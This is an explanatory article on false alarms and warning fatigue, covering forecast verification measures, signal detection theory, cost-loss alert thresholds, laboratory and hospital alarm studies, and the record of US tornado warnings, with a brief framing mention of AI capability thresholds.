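# False alarms and warning fatigue: evidence from tornado, earthquake and missile alerts, and thresholds for AI capability alerts

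## What is a false alarm, and how is it counted?

A false alarm is an alert about a danger that does not arrive. Weather services, earthquake networks, civil defence agencies and hospitals all have to issue alerts on incomplete evidence, so they all sometimes raise false alarms and sometimes miss real dangers. Issuing alerts earlier, on weaker evidence, catches more real dangers but raises more false alarms. Besides wasting people's time, false alarms may lead those who have sheltered several times for nothing to stop sheltering, even when a later alert is correct.

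Psychologists, meteorologists and economists have looked for this effect in laboratories and in places prone to tornadoes and earthquakes. Companies that build AI models now face the same problem. Some have said in advance what level of dangerous ability, in hacking for example, would require them to add stronger safeguards, and they must judge from imperfect tests whether a new model has reached that level.

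Comparing alert systems requires counting their errors in the same way. Suppose a weather service watches 1,000 storms, ten of which produce a tornado. The service issues warnings for 28 storms, including seven of those ten.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 7 hits | 21 false alarms | 28 |
| No warning | 3 misses | 969 correct negatives | 972 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

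A hit is an alert followed by the event, a miss is an event with no alert, and a false alarm is an alert with no event. The fourth outcome is no alert and no event, such as a storm that produces no tornado and gets no warning.

The probability of detection is the share of events that had an alert beforehand, here 7 of 10, or 70%. The false alarm ratio is the share of alerts that no event followed, here 21 of 28, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of non-events for which the service gave an alert, here 21 of 990, or about 2%. The ratio and the rate use the same 21 false alarms and differ only in the denominator. Residents who hear the warnings get a sense of the ratio, because no event follows three in four of them. The rate is a better guide to the forecasters' skill at recognising harmless storms, which is fairly good here.

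Specialists confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) surveyed the American Meteorological Society's journals from 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 of the 26 articles that used the terms did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The paper corrects an earlier article by the same researchers, *False alarms and close calls*, which had used "false alarm rate" for the share of US tornado warnings that no tornado followed. That share, about three in four in 2003, is the ratio. The correction recommends calling the rate "probability of false detection" and the ratio "probability of false alarm", and asks researchers to show their calculation. The Japan Meteorological Agency (2019) notes that false alarms are sometimes divided by the total number of cases instead, which gives 21 of 1,000 in the example.

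Overall accuracy, the share of storms that the service judged correctly, is misleading when the event is rare. The service in the example judged 976 of 1,000 storms correctly, but a service that never issued a warning would have judged 990 correctly.

### Base rates

The base rate is how often the event occurs among all the cases the system watches. In the example it is 1%, and this low rate, more than any weakness in the detector, explains why most of the warnings are false. A small percentage of the 990 quiet storms is more storms than a large percentage of the ten tornadic ones.

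CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives a worked example of daily rain forecasts over a made-up year. The forecasters predict rain on 120 days and are wrong on 38 of them. They detect 78% of the rainy days, not much better than the tornado service, and their false alarm rate is 15%, about seven times the tornado service's. Yet their false alarm ratio is only 32%, less than half the tornado figure, because rain is much more common than tornadoes, falling on 105 of the 365 days.

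The relation between the measures is exact. Write b for the base rate, D for the probability of detection and F for the false alarm rate:

false alarm ratio = (1 − b) × F ÷ [(1 − b) × F + b × D]

The false alarm ratio depends on how common tornadoes are, even when the detector stays the same. If one storm in ten produced a tornado, the ratio would fall from 75% to about 21%. If one in a thousand did, it would rise to about 97%. To bring the ratio down to 50% at the original base rate while still catching seven tornadoes, forecasters could have only seven false alarms, which means issuing no warning for 983 of the 990 quiet storms.

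The same is true of medical tests. In an online text on prediction, Petersen supposes that 0.3% of people have HIV, that the test detects 95% of them, and that 1% of all tests come back positive. The chance that a person with a positive result has the virus is then 95% × 0.3% ÷ 1%, or 28.5%. Petersen observes that most people guess far higher because they pay too little attention to the 0.3% base rate.

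In practice the base rate may be hard to determine, because somebody has to decide what counts as a case. Nobody records the occasions when a forecaster considered a tornado warning, decided against it and was right. Glahn (2005), of the US National Weather Service, pointed out that the probability of detection and the false alarm ratio can be calculated without this count, whereas any measure that needs it rests on an assumption. He was responding to the tornado researcher Harold Brooks, who had set aside the trivially easy cases and assumed that tornadoes occur in a tenth of the difficult ones. Glahn asked how much the results depended on the one-tenth figure, and whether the line between easy and difficult cases might have moved over the years.

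This choice strongly affects the false alarm rate. If only 100 of the 1,000 storms in the example were difficult enough to count, and all the warnings and tornadoes fell among them, the rate would rise from 2% to 23% (21 of 90), even though the service had done nothing differently. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) kept the figure of 0.1 but called it arbitrary. They wrote that it was unlikely to be as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.2, and that the choice of figure changed their numbers but not their general findings.

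Hits and misses also need to be defined. Until October 2007, the National Weather Service counted a warning as a hit even if it went out after the tornado had touched down. Brooks and Correia object that, under this rule, a system that only spotted tornadoes already on the ground could get a perfect detection score without giving anyone advance notice. Glahn adds that staff search harder for a tornado where they expected one, so the records may omit some that struck places without warnings.

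### Detector quality and the alert threshold

Operators can change an alert system's errors by improving its detector or by moving its alert threshold, the strength of evidence needed to trigger an alert. Signal detection theory is the standard way to tell the effects of these two changes apart. It came out of work in the 1950s on detecting electronic signals in noise, and the classic text is a 1966 book by David Green and John Swets.

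The theory treats the evidence in each case as a single number, and the forecaster warns when that number reaches a threshold. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to have higher numbers than storms that don't, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold can avoid all errors. The detector's quality is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. Moving the threshold changes the mix of errors but not d′.

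A memory test described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why people's ability to tell old faces from new ones should be measured separately from how much evidence they need before saying "old". Two people study 25 faces and then have to pick them out from 25 new ones. The first says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, averaging 84% correct. The second says "old" to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones, averaging 74%. Both have a d′ of 2.0, on the usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, so by this measure their memories are equally good. The second person scores lower because they need less evidence before saying "old".

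The same assumption gives the tornado service a d′ of about 2.55. We can then calculate what would happen if its forecasters became stricter or more lenient while their radar and understanding of storms stayed the same.

| Threshold | Tornadoes caught, of 10 | False alarms | Warnings | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| As in the example | 7 | 21 | 28 | 75% |
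| Lenient | 9 | 101 | 110 | 92% |

Catching seven tornadoes instead of five adds 16 false alarms, and catching nine instead of seven adds another 80. Plotting the probability of detection against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold produces the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, which analysts first used to assess how well radar in the Second World War distinguished enemy planes from interference. A better detector has a higher curve, whereas changing the threshold only moves a detector along its existing curve. Brooks and Correia interpret the fall in both false alarms and detections in US tornado warnings after 2011 as a move along the curve, with about the same underlying skill.

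The false alarm ratio alone cannot show which of two warning systems is better, because the system with the lower ratio may have a better detector or may just issue fewer warnings.

Improving the detector is the only way to reduce both misses and false alarms. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes an experiment in which general radiologists read mammograms in their usual way and then, months later, with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer. At a false alarm rate of 20%, their detection of cancers rose from 67% to 80%. With the same improvement, they could instead have kept detection where it was and cut the false alarm rate from 20% to 8%. Choosing between more detections and fewer false alarms is a separate decision from improving the detector.

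### When is an alert worth acting on?

The simplest answer is the cost-loss rule, which is to act when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting prevents. Above that probability, acting saves money on average. Suppose that each tornado warning costs the people under it $10,000 in lost work, and that sheltering in time prevents $200,000 of harm if the tornado comes. Sheltering is then worthwhile at any probability above 5%. If three in four warnings are false alarms, the probability of a tornado is 25%, well above that threshold.

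In *The Relationship Between ROC, Performance, and the Quality-Decision Threshold Diagrams*, Brooks (2020) writes the rule in terms of errors: act if the probability exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. The two versions agree if the cost of a miss means the extra cost compared with a hit. In the example, that is $200,000 minus the $10,000 that sheltering would have cost anyway, and 10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 190,000) is again 5%.

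The rule also indicates where the service should set its threshold. For the three thresholds above, the harm prevented less the cost of all the warnings comes to:

| Threshold | If sheltering prevents $200,000 per tornado | If it prevents $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | $900,000 | $9.9 million |
| As in the example | $1,120,000 | $13.7 million |
| Lenient | $700,000 | $16.9 million |

Of the three thresholds, the middle one is best at the smaller loss and the lenient one is best at the larger loss, despite its false alarm ratio of 92%. CAWCR similarly notes that deliberately over-forecasting fog at airports may be justified because the consequences of missing it are so serious.

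The lenient threshold does worse than the middle one, even though its 110 warnings have an average chance of about 8% of being right, above the 5% that the rule requires when the loss is $200,000. That average includes the strong cases that the service would have warned on anyway. A threshold has to pass the test on its weakest alerts, and here the 82 extra warnings catch two more tornadoes, a chance of about 2.4% each, so on the whole they are not worth giving.

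Swets and colleagues give a general formula, which other researchers derived in 1954. Leaving out the benefits of correct decisions, which one can fold into the costs, it runs:

best threshold = (non-events ÷ events) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The result is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence must be in a storm with a tornado than in one without. In the example it is 99 × (10,000 ÷ 190,000), or about 5.2, which corresponds to a 5% probability of a tornado. Under the formula, the threshold should be stricter when the event is rarer and more lenient when misses do more harm, and these two considerations often conflict. *Better Decisions through Science* (2000), an article for general readers by the same three authors, gives the example of cracks in aircraft wings. Cracks are so rare that a very lenient threshold would ground an unworkable number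 of sound planes, even though the risk to lives seems to call for one.

They also criticise carrying a threshold over to a new use, because a threshold that suits one use of a detector may be quite wrong for another. Laboratories first chose the cut-offs for HIV antibody tests to screen donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. They kept the same cut-offs when they began testing people, to whom a false alarm does much more harm.

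### Cry-wolf effect, warning fatigue and operator error

The calculations so far assume that everyone responds to every alert, even after twenty false ones. Swets and colleagues doubted that this was true of airline pilots. Cockpit alarms had only moderately accurate sensors and fairly lenient thresholds, so false alarms were frequent, which raised fears that pilots would ignore a real emergency or respond to it slowly. If people's responses do depend on how credible they find the alerts, the best threshold may change, and finding it takes a longer calculation.

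People may respond less to alerts because earlier ones proved false, which is called the cry-wolf effect, or because there are many alerts, whether true or false, which is called warning fatigue. Someone who gets 28 tornado warnings in a season, each followed by a tornado, may tire of them but has no reason to distrust the next one. Someone whose only warning in ten years was false may distrust the next one without being tired of warnings.

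A more accurate detector should reduce the cry-wolf effect even if it sends just as many alerts, but reducing warning fatigue requires sending fewer alerts, which could mean leaving out some true ones. Field data rarely separate the two effects cleanly because a stricter threshold tends to reduce both the number of alerts and the false alarm ratio, as in the tornado example. Whether either effect is large in real emergencies is disputed. *False alarms and close calls* questions the conventional wisdom that false alarms make the public less willing to respond.

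Some false alerts come from an operator's mistake and involve no detector. The missile warning sent to people in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 was an accidental message with no evidence behind it. By contrast, a Soviet early-warning system produced a false alarm in the sense used above in 1983, when it reported American missiles after sunlight caught high-altitude clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that report to be false. Raising the alert threshold would not have prevented the Hawaii alert; preventing that kind of error depends on safeguards in the sending software and checks on the person using it. The usual measures also fit the Hawaii case poorly. With one alert and no missile, the false alarm ratio is 100%, and the probability of detection is undefined because there was nothing to detect. The people who received the message had no way of knowing at first which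 kind of error had caused it, and an operator's mistake could damage their trust in later alerts as much as a faulty sensor would.

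## What do laboratory and workplace studies show about repeated false alarms?

Much of the research on the cry-wolf effect builds on experiments by Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, who collected them in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Breznitz threatened volunteers with a painful electric shock and then cancelled it. In one version, volunteers received three successive warnings over three minutes and could protect themselves at any time before the shock was due. Breznitz studied both their fear and whether they used the protection. According to *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a Nautilus magazine article on disaster warnings, every false alarm reduced the volunteers' trust in the warnings.

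Fear can fall without protective behaviour falling too, because a calm person can still take shelter. Breznitz tried to separate the two. Most of the volunteers who protected themselves did so as soon as warning A began, so in a later experiment he used the instructions to control when volunteers had to decide. Other experiments in the book varied the pacing of the warnings and the probability of the shock, and tested whether explaining the cause of a false alarm could restore credibility.

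Fear is also an imperfect sign of belief. In 1971 Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. Half of them also did a stressful task that ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. After the task, they showed less fear, as measured by heart rate, than the people who had only waited. Relief at finishing the task calmed them, although the shock was still coming. So volunteers who are calmer after several cancelled shocks may still believe the warnings. Volunteers may also suspect that the experimenter never meant to give the shock, while residents under a tornado warning have no reason for such a suspicion.

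### Probability matching

Later researchers interrupted people's work with alarms and counted how many they answered. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, had 138 students do a demanding computer task while alarms modelled on those in airliner cockpits went off. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered roughly a quarter. The other 10% answered all the alarms or none. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a dissertation with the same design, found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

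Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, a person who answers a random quarter of them catches a quarter of the real emergencies and makes the right choice on 62.5% of the alarms. Ignoring them all would be right 75% of the time, while answering them all would be right 25% of the time but would catch every emergency. Under the cost-loss rule, the best choice is to answer every alarm or ignore every alarm, depending on how much harm a miss does.

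Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of alarms, including the very unreliable ones common in real workplaces. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did sums to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. When a red light marked a container as probably faulty, the student had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass. The researchers kept the detector the same and changed only the share of containers that were faulty, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the red lights were correct. Before the experiment, each student did 100 practice rounds, with a buzzer for every mistake, and then saw the system's exact error counts.

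In the second half of the experiment, the students answered about 16% of the alarms when 10% were true, and almost all of them when 70% or 90% were true. Individual students behaved very differently, although the averages resemble probability matching. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. The second group generally answered more often than probability matching predicts, although the difference could have been chance when 30% of the alarms were true.

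| Share of alarms that were true | Share answered by students with a mixed strategy | Strategy with the best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | Ignore all |
| 30% | 47% | Ignore all |
| 50% | 66% | Either |
| 70% | 84% | Answer all |

The scoring rule explains why so many students ignored the alarms. They gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one, whether the mistake was a miss or a false alarm. When the two errors are equally bad, acting is worthwhile under the cost-loss rule only if the alarm is more likely true than false. The students who ignored alarms with a 10% or 30% chance of being true were therefore maximising their expected score, and the students with unreliable alarms also completed more of their sums. Manzey and colleagues call this choice rational, though not with respect to safety. In the tornado example, where a miss does far more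 harm than a false alarm, ignoring warnings this unreliable would be a serious mistake. The experiment shows that people notice how reliable an alarm is and adjust to it, but it is weaker evidence of how far they would adjust if their lives were at stake.

False alarms can also slow people down without stopping them from responding. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of the alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

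The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared in the second experiment, in which 80 other students could check whether an alarm was true before deciding. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their sums. Of the 32 students whose alarms were true 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half of them, and the most common response was to check. Students with the least reliable alarms made the right decision on 98% of them, compared with 87% for students whose alarms were 90% true, many of whom acted without checking. Checking left less time for other work, and students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms filled about 61 supply orders each, compared with about 75 when checking was impossible.

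Students accepted a 10% risk of acting on a false alarm but not a 10% risk of missing a faulty container, even though either mistake lost them two points. Even when checking took about 14 seconds, in a third experiment, only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of the alarms. The benefit of checking depended on workload, which Manzey and colleagues raised in a fourth experiment by adding another task.

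### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, an engineering researcher in Israel, distinguished between compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is staying at ease when it is silent. He proposed that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance. Someone who has sheltered from several tornadoes that never came may not take shelter at the next siren but still sleep soundly on quiet nights. After a tornado hits their house without warning, a person may obey every siren and also lie awake during ordinary storms.

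Compliance should fall as the false alarm ratio rises, while reliance should fall as a larger share of silences turn out to be wrong. In the tornado example, 3 of 972 silences are wrong.

Several experiments, including work by Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens, support Meyer's account, as do the chemical plant results. In the three groups where at least 86% of the green lights were correct, every student trusted the green light, although between half and nine-tenths of the red lights were false. Reliance fell sharply only in the group whose green lights were wrong 59% of the time, and even there only two of ten students began to treat nearly every green light as an alarm. Students were more sensitive to misses when they could check, and they checked green lights significantly more often when 7% were wrong than when 2% were.

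Manzey and colleagues cite three other studies that found false alarms also reduced reliance: Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), Rice (2009), and Meyer, Wiczorek and Guenzler (2013). Manzey and colleagues did not design their own experiments to detect this effect, so their failure to find it is weak evidence against it. One plausible explanation for the effect is that people who experience many false alarms decide the whole system is bad and also stop trusting it when it is silent.

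People who conclude from frequent false alarms that a service will also miss real events are often mistaken, because the false alarms may only reflect a lenient threshold. In the tornado example, when no warning is issued, a tornado follows in one case out of 890 under the lenient threshold and in five out of 990 under the strict one. A resident who responded to the lenient service's false alarms by worrying when it issued no warning would be distrusting the more dependable of the two services on this point.

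Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measured compliance and reliance by comparing each person's decisions with and without an aid. Their 80 students judged from the length of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty, first alone and then with a red or green cue. Compliance was how much less evidence a student needed to reject a product when the cue was red, and reliance was how much more they needed when it was green. One aid was right 90% of the time and the other 70%, and the researchers set the difficulty so that the students' own ability would lie between the two. Students followed the better aid too little and the worse one too much. Feedback on whether each decision was right increased their trust in the better aid and improved their results with it, but did not stop them from following the worse one.

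*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) compares the effects of false alarms and misses in an online game about preparing for extreme seasons. According to Nautilus, players received forecasts for ten seasons, each giving the probability of a normal or an extreme season, and could spend points on protection. Players whose forecasts often raised false alarms spent less on protection than players with more accurate forecasts. Players whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not the forecast warned of one, because they had stopped trusting forecasts of a safe season.

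False alarms lowered compliance and misses lowered reliance, which fits Meyer's distinction. Lower reliance left these players better protected, but they also paid for protection in many seasons when they did not need it. So a forecaster who withholds doubtful alerts to preserve credibility may get more compliance with the remaining alerts, but may also make people less likely to assume they are safe when there is no alert. Whether the extra protection is wasteful depends on its price. Hembach-Stunden told Nautilus that the right balance between false alarms and misses depends heavily on what is at risk.

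### Warnings to drivers

Driving experiments can isolate the effect of a single false alarm. Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz (2023), in *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, put 110 drivers in a simulator on a busy motorway. At three points, an ambulance or police car could come up behind them. Some drivers got an in-car alert 15 seconds before the vehicle was due to overtake, some got an alert but no vehicle came, and a control group got no alerts. Drivers who received only true alerts moved over sooner, an average of 17.5 seconds after the vehicle came into view, compared with 21.1 seconds for the control group.

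At the third event, drivers who had received only true alerts moved over in 14.2 seconds, while those with at least one false alert took 18.3. Drivers with two earlier false alerts took about two seconds longer than drivers with one, but that difference was not statistically significant. At the second event, the times were similar, at 17.1 seconds after a true alert and 17.9 after a false one.

A second simulator experiment found a larger effect after one false alert. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 drivers three alerts, one of them false, and varied only whether the false one came first or second. At their first true alert, drivers who had already received a false one delayed the emergency vehicle by 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers whose first alert was true. By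 the third alert, when both groups had received one true and one false alert, the delays were 4.0 and 3.6 seconds, and the order no longer made a significant difference.

The two experiments disagree on how much one initial false alert matters. They measured slightly different outcomes (how long drivers took to move over in 2023, and how long the emergency vehicle was delayed in 2026), and each condition had few participants. The 2026 results do suggest that a false alarm does the most damage when people have no other experience of the system, and that a correct alert can repair much of that damage.

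Some research finds no link between an alert's reliability and people's response. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed 48 drivers short dashcam clips, half of which contained a hazard, and asked them to press a key as soon as they saw one. The presence or absence of a beep correctly indicated whether a clip contained a hazard 80% of the time for one group and 50% of the time, no better than chance, for the other. Neither group found hazards faster or more accurately with beeps than without them.

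This may be an extreme cry-wolf effect, in which drivers stopped listening even when only one beep in five was false. The beeps did speed drivers up in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, where every clip contained a hazard and no beep was false. A beep half a second before the hazard helped more than one as it began. But the drivers may not have needed the beeps, since they already judged about 93% of the hazards correctly.

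Song and Wolfe also suggest that the number of false alarms may matter. Their participants heard at least 20, while several earlier experiments that found similar compliance at different false alarm levels had exposed participants to eight or fewer. If the number of false alarms matters more than the share of alarms that are false, the drivers' response resembles warning fatigue as much as a cry-wolf effect.

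Two other driving studies, summarised by Weibull and colleagues, suggest that false alarms change behaviour only above a certain rate. In one, drivers aged 18 to 24 changed their behaviour only at the highest false alarm level, above 60%, and drivers over 60 did not change at all. In the other, which used records of everyday driving, behaviour stayed much the same while between 60% and 95% of warnings were reliable. Both fit the idea that people tolerate false alarms when they are a minority of warnings. Most US tornado warnings are false alarms, so this tolerance may not extend to them.

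### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff hear far more alarms than drivers do, and most of those alarms need no action. Manufacturers of patient monitors choose thresholds that trigger easily, because missing an emergency could kill the patient. *Nurses’ reactions to alarms in a neonatal intensive care unit* (Bitan, Meyer and colleagues, 2004) lists several earlier counts. O'Carroll (1986) found that eight of 1,455 intensive care alarms indicated a real danger. Lawless (1994) judged 68% of the alarms in a children's unit false and more than 94% clinically insignificant. Tsien and Fackler (1997), also in a children's unit, counted 86% as false and 8% as genuine clinical alarms.

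The difference between Lawless's two figures is the alarms that were technically correct but did not matter, such as those set off by a brief dip in a reading that soon recovered. They take up a nurse's attention just as false alarms do, and a more accurate sensor would not remove them because the readings are already correct.

Bitan and colleagues observed nurses in a neonatal unit in Beer Sheva, Israel, for almost 31 hours. Each monitor sounded 16.7 times an hour, so a nurse with three babies heard about 50 alarms an hour. At least one of her monitors was sounding about 19% of the time. Nurses went to treat the baby within a minute of only about 10% of alarms. Even those treatments may not have been responses to the alarms, since nurses treated each baby 6.4 times an hour anyway, or in about one minute out of ten.

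The nurses still paid some attention to the monitors. Treatment was about twice as likely after an oxygen or heart rate alarm that lasted more than five seconds as it was without an alarm. The researchers concluded that the nurses registered alarms, judged their urgency and fitted any response into their other work. Unlike the students with unreliable alarms in the chemical plant, who could only guess which ones were true, the nurses could use the length of the alarm and their knowledge of the baby.

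Ignoring most alarms can be sensible and still do harm, because a real emergency may sound like all the others. In one survey that Bitan and colleagues cite, 57% of Canadian anaesthetists had deliberately switched off alarms because too many were false. In another study, anaesthetists responded to fewer than half of the alarms during most phases of surgery. A lenient threshold meant to prevent missed emergencies can therefore cause them if it leads staff to disable the alarm. The noise also burdens patients and staff, and in one study staff could identify the source of an alarm by ear less than half the time. According to Nautilus, alarm fatigue among nurses can compromise care and raise the risk of accidents and death.

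The obvious remedy is to sound fewer alarms. In the Beer Sheva unit, only eight of the 16.7 hourly alarms on each monitor lasted longer than five seconds. If the monitors had waited five seconds before sounding, there would have been about half as many alarms, but the rest would have come five seconds later. The alarms removed seemed to have little effect on what the nurses did, so the remaining ones would have been more informative.

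Research on alarm fatigue most often links hospital staff's response to how informative the alarms are, and offers little support for the idea that the total number directly determines whether staff respond. Hospitals have strong incentives to reduce the number of alarms, but making the alarms more informative may matter more. A programme that removed true and false alarms in equal proportion would make the ward quieter but give nurses no more reason to believe the next alarm.

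Air traffic controllers handling en route aircraft are an exception to the general pattern. Many of the alerts telling them that two aircraft are on course to pass too close are false, yet these controllers have shown no sign of a cry-wolf effect. They often saw the problem themselves and changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. When a conflict was hard to visualise, they relied on the system more but complied with its alerts less.

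### How much of this applies to public warnings?

Response rates from laboratories are a poor guide to how many residents will take shelter from a tornado, because residents can hardly match their response to a false alarm ratio they do not know. The students in the chemical plant study had 100 practice rounds and an exact count of the system's errors. A nurse may hear more alarms in an hour than a household gets tornado warnings in ten years, and she can check at once whether each one matters. Residents often get only a few warnings a year and may never find out whether a tornado touched down nearby. Nautilus describes surveys in the south-eastern United States which found that people are very bad at estimating how many of their warnings are false. LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment is closer to the public's situation because it is about weather, but laboratory volunteers make many decisions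 in one sitting and risk only points or money.

The stakes differ as well. The students lost two points for ignoring an alarm. Even so, they were reluctant to let a possibly faulty container pass, which suggests that people would take more care if a miss could kill them. But sheltering or evacuating takes much more time and effort than pressing a key.

The habit of checking seems more likely to carry over. In Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people below a large dam in Washington state, the dam's warning system raised eight false alarms in about four years. The first, in July 2020, announced that the dam had failed and sent residents into a traffic jam. One resident, Collienne Becker, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found nobody else coming. However, the director of the town's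 centre for older people said the experience had left it better prepared. These are a few people's accounts from one town, but they suggest that false alarms can weaken response even when they come only about twice a year.

Checking an alarm took the students eight seconds of arithmetic. Carnation's residents would have at most an hour to evacuate if the dam failed, and a tornado may leave people only minutes. Sceptical people can still act in time if an official quickly confirms the warning, but if they have to search for confirmation themselves, they may lose the time the early warning gave them.

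The 2026 driving experiment by Weibull and colleagues may be the nearest laboratory parallel to a rare public alert, because its drivers had never used the system before. A false first alert made them much slower to respond to the next one, but a single true alert closed most of that gap within minutes. A town with a new siren could go decades before a true alarm reduced the effect of a false one in this way.

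## Do false alarms make people ignore tornado warnings?

Few public warnings are false as often as US tornado warnings, so if false alarms teach people to ignore alerts, the effect should show up here. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues put the share of false alarms at 74% over about five years to January 2014 (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015). Official advice is to shelter as soon as a warning arrives, so a family that always follows it will take cover when no tornado comes at least 74% of the time.

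Some researchers have found that people in places with more false alarms shelter less and are more likely to die in a tornado. Others have found no such difference. The disagreement matters to forecasters because the National Weather Service appears to have already acted on the first view and missed more tornadoes as a result.

### The record since 1986

Tornado warnings covered whole counties until October 2007. Each warning now covers an area along the storm's likely track and lasts for a set time, often 30 minutes. Brooks and Correia sorted the recorded tornadoes by whether forecasters issued a warning before touchdown, while the tornado was on the ground, or not at all.

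| Year | Warned before touchdown | Warned while on the ground | Never warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 1996 | 51% | 8% | 41% |
| 2006 | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2013 | 53% | 12% | 35% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

The share of tornadoes warned in advance rose substantially until the early 2000s, changed little for a decade, and then fell sharply in 2012. The false alarm ratio had been falling slowly, and it also dropped in 2012. When forecasters did warn before touchdown, they gave an average of 18.8 minutes' notice from 1986 to 2011 and 15.6 minutes from 2012 to 2016.

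Brooks and Correia attribute the break mainly to a stricter alert threshold, and also to a cut in the default length of a warning from 45 minutes to 30. They infer the stricter threshold from the pattern of errors. The timing fits, because officials and investigators had called for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, especially the one that struck Joplin, Missouri. The mix of weak and strong tornadoes had changed little, as had their time on the ground. Forecasters were under no such pressure over severe thunderstorm warnings, which showed little or no change in 2012.

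Lowering the false alarm ratio greatly reduced detection. When about 75% of warnings are false, the signal detection model that Brooks and Correia use predicts that detection falls by about two percentage points for each point cut from the false alarm ratio. Detection before touchdown averaged 66% from 2008 to 2011 and 53% from 2012 to 2016, so the ratio probably fell by about six points. The fall in detection was concentrated among weak tornadoes, rated EF0 or EF1 on the Weather Service's damage scale, which runs to EF5. Kennedy, Brooks and Correia (2019), in *NWS Tornado Warnings*, found the same break in 2012 in regional records that run to 2017.

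Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, have since followed the record to 2022 in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, written for the Commerce Department's inspector general. They compared the warnings with the Weather Service's own goals, which are a false alarm ratio of at most 71%, an average of at least 13 minutes' notice, and a warning in force for at least 72% of the average tornado's time on the ground. The Service met the false alarm goal in nine of 12 years but consistently missed the other two. Bewley and colleagues could not establish why detection and notice had declined, though they cite Brooks and Correia's explanation. Nor could they explain why local forecast offices differed widely on all three measures, even where tornadoes were about equally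 common.

The official average lead time slightly overstates the Service's performance. Since 2008 it has been an average over every minute that a tornado spends on the ground, with a zero for each minute that no warning covers, so a warning issued after the tornado touches down can still have a positive lead time. One Texas tornado in December 2022 had been on the ground for seven minutes before the warning went out, yet its official lead time was 2.65 minutes. Public documents still describe the figure as the time between the warning and the tornado. Bewley and colleagues calculated that the official method gives a result 0.85 minutes, or 12%, longer than the method described in those documents. This implies an official average of about eight minutes since 2017, against the goal of 13. For tornadoes rated EF3 or higher, which cause most tornado deaths, the Service has met the goal since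 2008.

### Evidence for an effect

Accepting more missed tornadoes to reduce false alarms protects people only if they respond better to the remaining warnings. Some advice to practitioners assumes they will. According to the UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing note *False alarms and near misses* (2023), warnings for hazards with a high false alarm ratio become less effective at prompting people to act early. Findings from tornado studies are more mixed.

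Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio, after allowing for factors such as the tornado's strength, how often tornadoes hit the area and how much notice people had. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The effect held across the different areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio. They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over those 19 years had cut deaths by 4% to 11%.

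Their results do not favour issuing fewer warnings, however. False alarms and lead time had effects of about equal size on casualties, and Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms. On that estimate, the 2012 shift should have left casualties roughly unchanged.

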